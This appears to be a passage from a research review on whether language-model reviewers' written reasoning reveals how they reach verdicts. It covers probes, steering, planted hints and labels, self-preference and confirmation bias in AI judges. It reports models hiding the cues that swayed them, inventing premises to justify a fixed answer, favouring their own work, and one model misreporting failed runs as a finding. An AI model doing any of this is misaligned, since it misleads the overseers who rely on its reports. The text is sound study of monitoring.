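They graded the probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model goes on to answer "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen question it goes on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUC of 0.99 doesn't mean that the probe predicts 99% of answers correctly, since accuracy also depends on the cutoff between a "yes" score and a "no" score.

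The table shows the range across the five models. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. In that test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer.

| Task | Example | Probe AUC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
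| Is this conduct acceptable? | "Keeping things clean" | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Does this contain an anachronism? | An iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is this sports sentence plausible? | "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does this follow from the premises? | The order of three books on a shelf | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

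The probe predicted judgements of conduct almost perfectly. It did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. The larger Gemma model, for example, got 65% of the deduction questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. This makes sense if the models work out much of the answer to a deduction problem as they write.

Removing the reasoning rarely changed an answer, but wrong reasoning often did. For anachronisms, wrong reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model, even though the probe could predict those answers almost perfectly before the reasoning, so an answer that is predictable early can still change. Judgements of conduct changed least. These percentages are rough, since even 0 changes in 50 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

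The removal test also can't establish that a model chose its answer early, because a model that doesn't need its reasoning might still work out the answer only when asked for it. On logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers, even though the probe predicted the answers rather poorly. The probe is better evidence of an early answer because it uses activations from before the reasoning.

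The contrary reasoning in this experiment came from outside the model, so the result doesn't show that a model's own reasoning would correct a bad first impression. A model reviewing the scheduler writes its own reasoning, and if it already leans towards "ready", it may never write the paragraph about the alarm that would have changed its verdict.

### Forcing the opposite answer

A probe can predict an answer without having found anything that produces it. With the Iwo Jima question, the activations might simply register that the sentence mentions an iPhone. Cox and colleagues therefore used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. At one layer of the model, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations x at every token, or piece of text, after the prompt:

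x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w flipped more answers than the random pushes for every model and task, and the difference was greatest in the two largest models. Strong random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, roughly what one would expect from guessing.

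When steering flipped a model's answer, the accompanying reasoning sometimes included an invented premise. When steered towards calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Another model had first judged "telling on people" inappropriate, but under steering it equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable, and approved of it.

At other times the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest. Another correctly worked out that a sports car was older than both a jeep and a wagon, but concluded that it was plausibly the newest.

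GPT-5-mini classified a sample of 200 flipped responses and found 47 with only invented premises, 40 with only a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both faults, so fewer than half had just one. It labeled the other 5 sound, which must be a mistake because every answer was wrong. When the researchers ran the classification again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. Strong steering damages a model's general reasoning, so many of the 108 were probably just incoherent.

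In a release review, an invented fact is more dangerous than a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning, because it is harder to detect. If the model wrote that the team had run all 200 alarm scenarios, a manager would have to open the file to find out that the team had run only 40. But she could spot the problem from the reasoning alone if the model listed two unfinished safeguards and three alarm failures, then concluded that nothing stood in the way of launch.

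Both faults also occur without steering. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a model answering a question in which meat prices have no logical link to the other foods mentioned. The model ignored the missing link and praised its chosen option for "elegantly connecting the hidden variables". In another response, the reasoning pointed to option B, but the model answered D. These are single examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

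Cox and colleagues acknowledge that some flips may come from steering the word "yes" or "no" directly, because they steered the model while it wrote its final answer as well as during its reasoning. The invented premises, such as Messi being a basketball player, suggest that steering also affected the reasoning, since steering the last word alone wouldn't produce them. To separate the two effects, they would have to stop steering before the answer, which they leave to future work.

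### Models trained to reason at length

The five models in that study are small and were not trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Cox and colleagues also tested a model that was, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. The probe did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models decide more of the answer while writing out their reasoning.

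Cox and colleagues' low flip rates may reflect the steering method more than the model. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning models decide to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, before they start to reason. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because its architecture needs a different steering technique.

In the two reasoning models that were steered, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning with an AUC above 0.9. This early prediction matched one made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and which way the decision was pushed. Steering along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

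In one example, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same limitation but then set the volume to 100, as if that would play the song.

Two other models classified the changes in reasoning and agreed on 161 cases where steering had made a model call a tool it otherwise wouldn't have called. In 108 of these, the model invented facts, settings or user wishes in its reasoning. In 48, it acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it on weak grounds. A model could easily approve the scheduler in this second way, by mentioning the 160 scenarios that the team hasn't run and then dismissing them as a matter for monitoring. Because Esakkiraja and colleagues forced these decisions, their counts show how models defend a fixed decision, but not how often they do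 so unprompted.

For much larger models, the difficulty of the question seems to matter a great deal. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared a probe's prediction of the final answer with the prediction of a monitor given only the reasoning so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before the monitor could. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from the start and stayed so throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed.

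On graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and improved gradually as DeepSeek-R1 wrote, at almost the same pace as the monitor. GPT-OSS 120B showed a weaker version of the same contrast. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) reports a similar result for tasks with several dependent steps, where the final answer becomes readable only near the end, and describes the earlier signals as a coarse gist rather than a plan.

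A model may need some reasoning to reach an answer but settle on it well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off three models' reasoning after every sentence and found that the answer usually became fixed in a single step. This happened after 13–23% of the text for one Gemma model and after 43–68% for GPT-OSS 20B. The study included only responses where reasoning had clearly helped, so these figures exclude answers the model could have given from the start.

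The text after the decisive step often included doubts and double checks, but they barely affected the answer. A sincere check that confirms an answer would also leave it unchanged, so Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the decisive step, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the changes came before it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 72% and 27%. The later text still had some influence on the answer, but much less than the earlier text.

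This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' finding that second thoughts were about twice as frequent in responses where the probe was less confident, though the two results seem to conflict. A model may write more second thoughts on questions that are hard for it and still keep writing them after its answer is fixed. For the manager, a late paragraph that begins "let me double-check the alarm results" is weak evidence that the verdict was still open.

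There is less evidence on the newest models, partly because companies keep the models' activations and full reasoning private. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra settles on a correct line of reasoning earlier than other models, works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tests 14 models, up to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks to measure how much they can do without written reasoning. The best of them succeed about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. A person could easily form an opinion of a hospital's release file in that time, though not review it properly.

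### Models trained to justify a given answer

A test for post-hoc reasoning is hard to validate because nobody knows for certain which ordinary responses are post hoc. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, addressed this by deliberately training a model to reason post hoc. They used Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and three kinds of puzzle, such as counting business days between dates. The 5,000 training examples for each kind of puzzle stated the correct answer in the prompt, and the model learned to write out the usual working anyway.

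They then measured what they call necessity. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and q the probability of the same answer when the model must reply without any:

Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A score near 0 means the model didn't need its reasoning, and a score near 1 means it did. During training, the score of the model trained to reason post hoc fell relative to that of a model trained normally on the same puzzles. This happened for all three kinds of puzzle, so the measure can detect this sort of post-hoc reasoning.

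The formula can give misleading scores when a model's answer has a very high probability. If removing the reasoning lowers that probability from 99% to 90%, the score is 0.83. A drop from 99% to 10% gives a score of 0.99. An auditor who saw only the first score might think the reasoning was essential, although the model would have given the same answer 90% of the time without it. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each model's scores with a baseline instead of interpreting them alone.

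Their test was also easy. The prompt always contained the correct answer, even after they removed the reasoning, so the model only had to repeat it. A reviewer that has formed its own mistaken view of the scheduler has no answer in its prompt to repeat, and the experiment doesn't show whether the measure would detect this case. They add that a good score doesn't prove that reasoning is faithful.

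### Snap judgements and combined evidence

None of these experiments used a release file, so what they imply for a release review depends on which of their tasks the review most resembles.

Judging whether the scheduler is ready resembles judging conduct in that the final question is whether its risks are acceptable, which no calculation can fully answer. Cox and colleagues found that judgements of acceptability were among the easiest to predict in advance and the hardest to shift with contrary reasoning. A release verdict is also a choice between acting and holding back, like the decision to call a tool. A file that opens by reporting 99.2% accuracy also makes a good first impression.

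The conduct questions, however, were only a few words long. To review the scheduler properly, a model has to connect the alarm's incomplete test results with the monitoring that depends on the alarm. This task is closer to logical deduction or graduate-level science, where the answer formed during the reasoning. A reviewer that opens documents one at a time also can't base its verdict on an incident log it hasn't read yet.

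But a model given a complicated question could answer an easier one instead, such as whether the file looks thorough, and fill in the details afterwards. In a deduction puzzle, this shortcut produces wrong answers that the experimenter can count. The question about the scheduler has no agreed right answer, so the shortcut could go unnoticed.

The verdict most likely comes from a mixture of reasoning and snap judgement. The model probably needs its reasoning to collect the facts and work out a failure rate of 7.5%, and a reader can check that part against the file. The step from 7.5% to "tolerable, with monitoring" most resembles a snap judgement, and the model may have made it on the first page. An auditor could test that step separately by cutting the reasoning off just after the list of facts, asking for a verdict, and then repeating this with more alarm failures in both the list and the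 file.

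## Influences that change a verdict and go unmentioned

A cue in the release file may determine a model's verdict before the model begins to reason, or it may steer the reasoning as the model writes it. Researchers measure how often models leave such influences out of their explanations by planting cues that change the answer and counting how many explanations mention them.

### Hints in exam questions

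Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave models a few example questions whose right answer was always (A), then tested whether they would argue for (A) on new questions where it was wrong. Their paper, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023), reports that cues of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. In their reasoning, the models justified the wrong option, sometimes by exploiting an ambiguity in the question, and did not mention the cue. When the models had no examples to imitate, writing out their reasoning could make them more susceptible to a cue than answering immediately.

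Turpin's explanation is that an answer depends partly on the written reasoning and partly on whatever led the model to write that reasoning, but the reader sees only the reasoning. This fits Zaman and Srivastava's later finding that reasoning can carry a professor's influence without mentioning the professor.

Turpin also noticed that a model would often reason normally until near the end, then add a caveat or make a mistake that led to the biased answer. In the scheduler review, a model would do the equivalent if it counted the alarm failures carefully, then called them acceptable in the last line. A manager short of time should probably read that line most carefully.

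Models trained to reason at length sometimes mention hints. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and examined the answers the hints changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

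Young ran a similar experiment on 12 reasoning models, most of them newer. He asked 498 questions with and without each hint, and every hint pointed to a wrong option. He counted a model as influenced if it switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning in those cases and judged whether it openly relied on the hint. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used barely predicted how often it acknowledged the hint.

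Young also scored the same responses with a program that searched for telltale phrases such as "professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other models judged the responses without a match.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
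| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. The models nearly always mentioned him, but Sonnet 4 often judged that their reasoning did not present his opinion as a reason for the answer. A release review could likewise mention the launch date without presenting it as a reason for the verdict. If the model writes "The team plans to launch on Monday", a reader can tell that it read the note but not whether the note affected the verdict.

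These rates also depend on the experiment. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. His method could also understate how faithful models are, because it counts a model as influenced even if the model would have switched to the hinted option anyway, and then as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

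The hint about an earlier conversation is the most relevant to release reviews, because a file that a team resubmits after fixing some faults may well contain the model's first verdict. The models in Young's experiment rarely acknowledged following their supposed earlier answers, although this hint changed far fewer answers than most of the others (650, compared with 3,232 for the unauthorised-access hint). Mythos Preview was similarly drawn to its earlier verdict when it found its review of the Opus 4.7 card.

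A manager who receives only the rationale will miss most mentions of the hint. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers, while DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 95.5% of its chains of thought and 72.5% of its final answers. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. Another possible explanation is that his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to that request leaves out nearly everything in the reasoning.

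### Invented labels on identical texts

Judging which of two texts is better resembles a release review more than answering an exam question does, because the judge has to weigh several qualities. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, taken from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories.

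After each pair of texts, the researchers added a made-up label for each one, such as "Response 2 was written recently (in 2025)" or a statement that the text dated from 1950. The judge chose a text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels, changed nothing else and asked again. A judge that ignored the labels would make the same choice both times, as cue invariance requires.

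Marioriyad and colleagues report a verdict shift rate, which measures how far the labels move the judge's choices, and a cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of written reasons that refer to the label. They define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but they calculate it as the difference between two selection rates. In an earlier study with two judges, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah's *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72 of 100 pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, and in 42 when the dates were swapped. The shift is 30 points, so at least 30 verdicts flipped, and more did if some flipped in favour of the older date.

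The table gives both rates for the date labels and five of the judges.

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Reasons mentioning the date | Shift, stories | Reasons mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
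| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date for either kind of text.

The date biased GPT-4o and Qwen3 about equally on factual answers, but only Qwen3 mentioned it often enough in its written reasons to give readers much chance of noticing. Mentioning the date did not make Qwen3 less susceptible to it. On stories, Qwen3 was nearly as biased but almost never mentioned the date, so a reviewer that discloses an influence when judging one kind of document may not disclose it when judging another.

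Labels for an author's education had the largest effect. Qwen3 shifted by 74 points towards stories by "educated" authors but mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons. Most judges also favoured older authors, but none of them mentioned age when judging stories. Gender labels had little effect, and no judge mentioned them.

Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity labels in 46% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, and Gemma in 25%, but the labels shifted Qwen3's choices by only 3 points overall and Gemma's not at all. Whether a model mentions a label is therefore unreliable evidence of whether the label affected its choices.

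Whether a judge should ignore the date is debatable. The judge is not told that the labels are false, and a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, so preferring the newer answer may be sensible. For stories, the date seems a poor reason. Failing to mention the date is harder to excuse, because GPT-4o could have cited it if it was a good reason.

For release reviews, the study's main weakness is that it tests only rationales. Each judge had to output its choice first and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better", so the explanation can't have produced the verdict. The prompt also asked about the merits of the chosen response, which gave judges little reason to discuss the label. None of the judges wrote a chain of thought. If they had, they might have mentioned the dates more often, as Young's models did with hints. The judges are also several generations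 old. Still, many managers will, like readers of these judgements, see only a verdict and a few lines of justification.

*The Silent Judge* adds a second version of Gemini, 2.5 Flash, and finds no mention of any label in any condition. It provides little independent support for the later study, since GPT-4o's date figures are identical in both. Its raw counts are more useful because they show that the date mattered little. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story in 77 pairs when it was labelled with the newer date and in 73 when it was labelled with the older one. Either the model favoured whichever story came first, or the better stories happened to come first. An experimenter who had tried only one arrangement of the labels could easily have attributed that whole preference to the date.

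### Who wrote the file

An author's name, like a flattering description of a code change, is not evidence of whether the scheduler's alarm works. But a release file often shows who wrote it, and the author may now be a language model, possibly the one reviewing the file.

In the label studies, judges tended to prefer texts labelled as written by a person. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story in 83 pairs when it was labelled as a person's work and the second as a language model's, and in 61 pairs when the labels were swapped. A reviewer with this bias would be too harsh on a model's work. Other researchers have worried about the opposite bias, self-preference, in which a model favours its own output.

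Labels can also affect a model's preference for its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng asked models to compare their own summaries of articles with other summaries. They found that swapping the authorship labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one dataset.

Anthropic's test for family bias isolates the effect of labels more cleanly. For the Mythos Preview card, the company asked models to score how safely an AI agent had behaved in a set of synthetic transcripts, some of which included an unacceptable action such as misleading the user. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's leading model. A small Claude model that was not among the graders had actually produced all of them, so any difference in average scores between the two attributions came from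 the label.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient when it thought Claude had written the transcript, especially if the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant. A bias this small would rarely change a release verdict, though it could matter for a borderline system.

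In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. She found that models preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch AI's own standard. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that apparent self-preference may partly reflect real differences in quality, but that can't explain Hong's finding, because the human work was better.

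The results are compatible because Anthropic varied only the label, while Hong's models compared work that differed in content. A model may choose its own report because the style is familiar, or because the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake also keeps it from recognising the mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a mistake from an earlier round of tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. If it had reviewed its own report, it would probably have rated that finding highly.

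A model that favours its own way of reasoning would still do so if the author's name were removed from a release file, and its rationale is unlikely to mention that preference. The model can report a name it has read, but it may be unable to detect that an argument seems convincing because it would have written the same one.

It is unclear how common self-preference is among models that judge other models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse. However, Garg (2026) found in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. A judge's trained character did shift its scores on identical stories, so a hospital's choice of reviewer also influences the verdict.

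### Counting the approvals that depend on the launch note

The comparison that Marioriyad and colleagues made with labels also works for the scheduler. Suppose an experimenter runs the review 100 times with the note about Monday's launch in the file and 100 times without it. In this invented case, the model approves the scheduler in 78 runs with the note and 52 without it. Of the 78 approvals, 3 mention the note in the chain of thought or the rationale.

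Without the note, the experimenter would expect only 52 approvals in 100 runs. Even if all 52 are among the 78, another 26 approvals would not have happened without the note:

(78 − 52) / 78 = 26 / 78 = 1/3

So at least a third of the approvals depend on the note. The true share could be higher, because the note might also lead the model to withhold approval in some runs where it would otherwise have approved. If the model sees the note and decides that Monday is too soon in 5 such runs, then only 47 of the 78 approvals would have happened without the note, and the other 31, or about 40%, depend on it. The share can't exceed 48 of the 78, or about 62%, because the model withholds approval in only 48 runs when the note is absent.

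Even if the model acknowledges the launch date's effect on the verdict in all 3 mentions, at least 23 of the 26 approvals that depend on the note don't mention it. The cue acknowledgment rate is 3 in 78, or about 4%. This is a little unfair because it includes approvals that didn't depend on the note, where the model had no reason to mention it. Among the 26 alone, the rate is at most 3 in 26, or about 12%. It may well be lower, because a sentence such as "staff should begin monitoring on Monday" mentions the launch without acknowledging that it affected the verdict.

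The figure of one third is an estimate from a limited number of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 46%. The experimenter can be fairly sure that the note matters, but not of how much it matters. She also can't tell which approvals depend on it. Reading them more closely is unlikely to help, because 75 of the 78 don't mention the note.

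## Weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion already formed

Biased weighing, also called confirmation bias, means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion the reviewer already favours. A model that does this when reviewing a release file accepts the favourable items as they stand and explains away the unfavourable ones. This differs from omission because the model can mention every item in the file and still treat them unequally.

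Suppose the model writes that the scheduler's accuracy is an excellent 99.2%, that the alarm passed 37 of 40 scenarios, and that the three failures were edge cases unlikely to come up on a ward. The numbers are all correct, but the model didn't check which schedules the 99.2% came from or how many of the errors were dangerous. It also dismissed the failures as atypical without checking whether the successes were typical, although a test set with unusual scenarios probably produced some unusual successes too. Excluding the three failures helps the case for deployment less than it seems to, because 37 successes in 37 scenarios are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%.

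Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, found that models could correctly identify contrary evidence and still fail to change their answers. They gave nine models general rules about things with made-up names, so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and then added one fact at a time. After each fact, they asked whether a hypothesis still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. When a fact overturned a hypothesis that GPT-5-mini had accepted, the model correctly labelled the fact as weakening 95% of the time but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time. GPT-5.1 changed its answer correctly in 3.5% of such cases, though it handled confirming facts almost perfectly.

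These figures come from puzzles about default rules, which hold unless an exception turns up. On puzzles about inherited properties, GPT-5-mini showed no bias. Extended reasoning nearly removed the bias on default rules in Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, so reasoning does not always prevent the bias. The rules of each puzzle also determine the right answer, so keeping the old one is clearly an error. A release reviewer, however, can reasonably write that three failures weaken the case and still approve the release if the rest of the case is strong enough.

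### When unequal scrutiny is reasonable

Surprising evidence often deserves more checking. Suppose a reviewer expects an alarm to fail in 1% of scenarios, based on long experience with similar alarms, and the test equipment records the wrong result 2% of the time. Only about a third of the recorded failures would be real, while about one in 5,000 recorded successes would actually be a failure. A reviewer with time to check only a few logs should start with the recorded failures.

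She has to check them, though, and accept what she finds. If the logs show that all three failures were real, she should raise her expectation of 1%. If she writes "edge cases" without opening the logs, she is using her expectation to dismiss the evidence, and citing the alarm's now spotless record in support of that expectation would count the same belief twice. The accuracy figure also needs checking, even though nobody finds it surprising, because a mistake in it could harm many patients.

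A single review rarely shows whether the reviewer went too far, but many reviews together can. If a reviewer is 70% confident that a system is ready and expects to be 80% confident after reading the file, she should say 80% now. Statisticians call this the martingale property. For a belief b and its later change Δb, it requires, for every starting value p:

E[Δb | b = p] = 0

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested for the martingale property by fitting a straight line that predicts the change in a model's belief from its starting belief. The slope should be zero. A positive slope means that, as the model reasons, it tends to move further towards the answer it already favoured. A second model, usually GPT-4o, estimated the beliefs by reading the reasoning.

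One task in the study resembles a release review. Six models played the senior reviewer who decides whether a conference accepts a research paper, given its abstract, the referees' comments and the replies. With no special instructions, all six models had positive slopes, between 0.07 and 0.10 per reasoning step. If a model starts one paper at 75% and another at 25%, a slope of that size widens the gap by 3 to 5 percentage points with each step. Asking the models to challenge their first beliefs left the average slope on this task almost unchanged. Across all three kinds of task, slopes were positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups that used a chain of thought.

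A positive slope could also arise innocently, if a model opens with cautious wording and ends with the confidence it should have had from the start. On forecasting questions, where the outcome later became known, steeper slopes went with worse predictions, which counts against that explanation. He and colleagues found no such link on paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are themselves unreliable.

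### How a prior belief affects the reasoning and its use

A prior belief could distort a review while the model writes its reasoning or when it turns the reasoning into a verdict. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated these two stages. For a question Q, belief B, reasoning R and answer A, they write:

P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

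The first factor on the right covers writing the reasoning, and the second covers using it.

Nobody can observe the belief directly, so they estimated it from the probability a model gives each option when it has to answer at once. They measured its strength by entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1 for n options with probabilities pᵢ:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Low entropy means a strong belief. If a model puts 90% on "ready" and 5% on each of the other two verdicts before reasoning, the normalized entropy H is 0.36. If it puts 50%, 30% and 20% on the three verdicts, H is 0.94.

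The main analysis tested Mistral-7B, a small model, on multiple-choice commonsense questions. When the model started with a strong belief in one answer, its reasoning was shorter, focused on explaining a single answer and did less to reject the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the model's initial answer. In a scheduler review, the same pattern would produce a short argument for "ready" with little explanation of why "not ready" is wrong.

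Short, one-sided reasoning is harmless on an easy question, and strong beliefs are often correct. But the model also tended to stay wrong when it started out confidently wrong, and those are the cases that matter to an auditor.

At the second stage, the clarity and completeness of the reasoning made less difference when the belief was strong. Wan and colleagues tested this more directly by giving one model's reasoning to a second model. They chose cases where the reasoning adequately supported an answer that the second model had not preferred. The second model adopted that answer in 38–51% of cases when its belief was strong, depending on the models and the questions, and in 57–83% when its belief was weak. The reasoning that Cox and colleagues edited also changed some answers but not others, and the strength of the initial belief may partly explain why.

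Wan and colleagues, however, found that models were more often unfaithful when their beliefs were weak. They call a model unfaithful when its answer departs from what its reasoning supports, a narrower meaning than the causal one. A model with a strong belief tends to write reasoning for the answer it already prefers and then give that answer, so the two match. A model near a toss-up can argue for one option and then choose another. When an approval follows neatly from its rationale, the reviewing model may therefore have been more strongly inclined to approve from the start.

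It is uncertain how far this carries over to a release file. The three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and common-sense questions require a model to recall the relevant facts, whereas a release file contains them. When Wan and colleagues added the relevant facts to one set of questions, reasoning improved the accuracy of two models by about twice as much as before, though the third gained slightly less. Having the test results in the file probably leaves a reviewing model less room for prejudice, but it still has to decide what three failures mean.

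### False assurances and false alarms in code review

Code review is closer to release review, because the model judges whether something is safe and can check claims against the code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) used pairs of functions, one with a security fault and one with the fault repaired. Models saw the code along with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others falsely claimed that a faulty function contained the missing safety check (false assurances) or that a repaired function lacked it (false alarms). A careful reader could refute most of the false notes from the code.

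True notes hardly helped. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations for the first four models.

| Model | Faults found, true notes | Faults found, false assurances | False assurances disputed | False alarms disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 28% | 80% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 14% | 49% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 7% | 26% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 45% | 36% |

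The figures for faults found by deepseek-v4-pro are based on only 29 functions. For deepseek-chat, false alarms raised accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. The model looked for the supposedly missing check, found it and cleared the function.

Some models flag nearly everything, which hides how much a false note influences them. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes:

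A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The measure A is zero if models follow both kinds of false note equally. It averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) in seven further models chosen before the test. False assurances lowered the fault detection rate by up to 19 percentage points, but false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven models.

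When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted false assurances almost as often as false alarms (76% and 79%), even though refuting an assurance means establishing that a check is absent. It could usually catch both kinds, but while auditing it mostly didn't look into the assurances. In the same test, it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances, which is worse for safety. Doubting alarms is useful when they are false, but a reviewer that tends to doubt them could easily dismiss three real failures as edge cases.

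Several of these models leaned heavily towards calling code vulnerable but often accepted an assurance that it was safe, so this is not quite confirmation bias. Liu and Gao also considered whether models follow evidence that fits their leaning, but dropped the idea because small, irrelevant changes to the prompt produced similar shifts. A note's reassuring content seems to matter more than whether it agrees with an earlier opinion. In the scheduler's case, a line in the file stating that nurses check every dose would likewise probably get less scrutiny than the failures it is supposed to make tolerable.

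### Willingness to flag and ability to tell good from bad

A reviewer who approves more systems may have become more lenient or worse at telling good systems from bad. Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 faulty functions and 40 of 100 sound ones. If a reassuring sentence in the prompt lowers these counts to 50 and 20, the model flags fewer functions of both kinds, but the 30-point difference remains. If the counts become 55 and 55, the model can no longer tell faulty functions from sound ones.

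Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured both counts in eight models while changing only the text around the code. They credited the code to a senior or a junior author, reported that an earlier analysis had passed or failed it, or changed how they described the task. For each kind of change, they compared the share of faults the models found with the alarming text and with the reassuring text. The average difference, as a percentage of the share found with neutral text, was 33% for the description of the task, 24% for the earlier result and 18% for the author.

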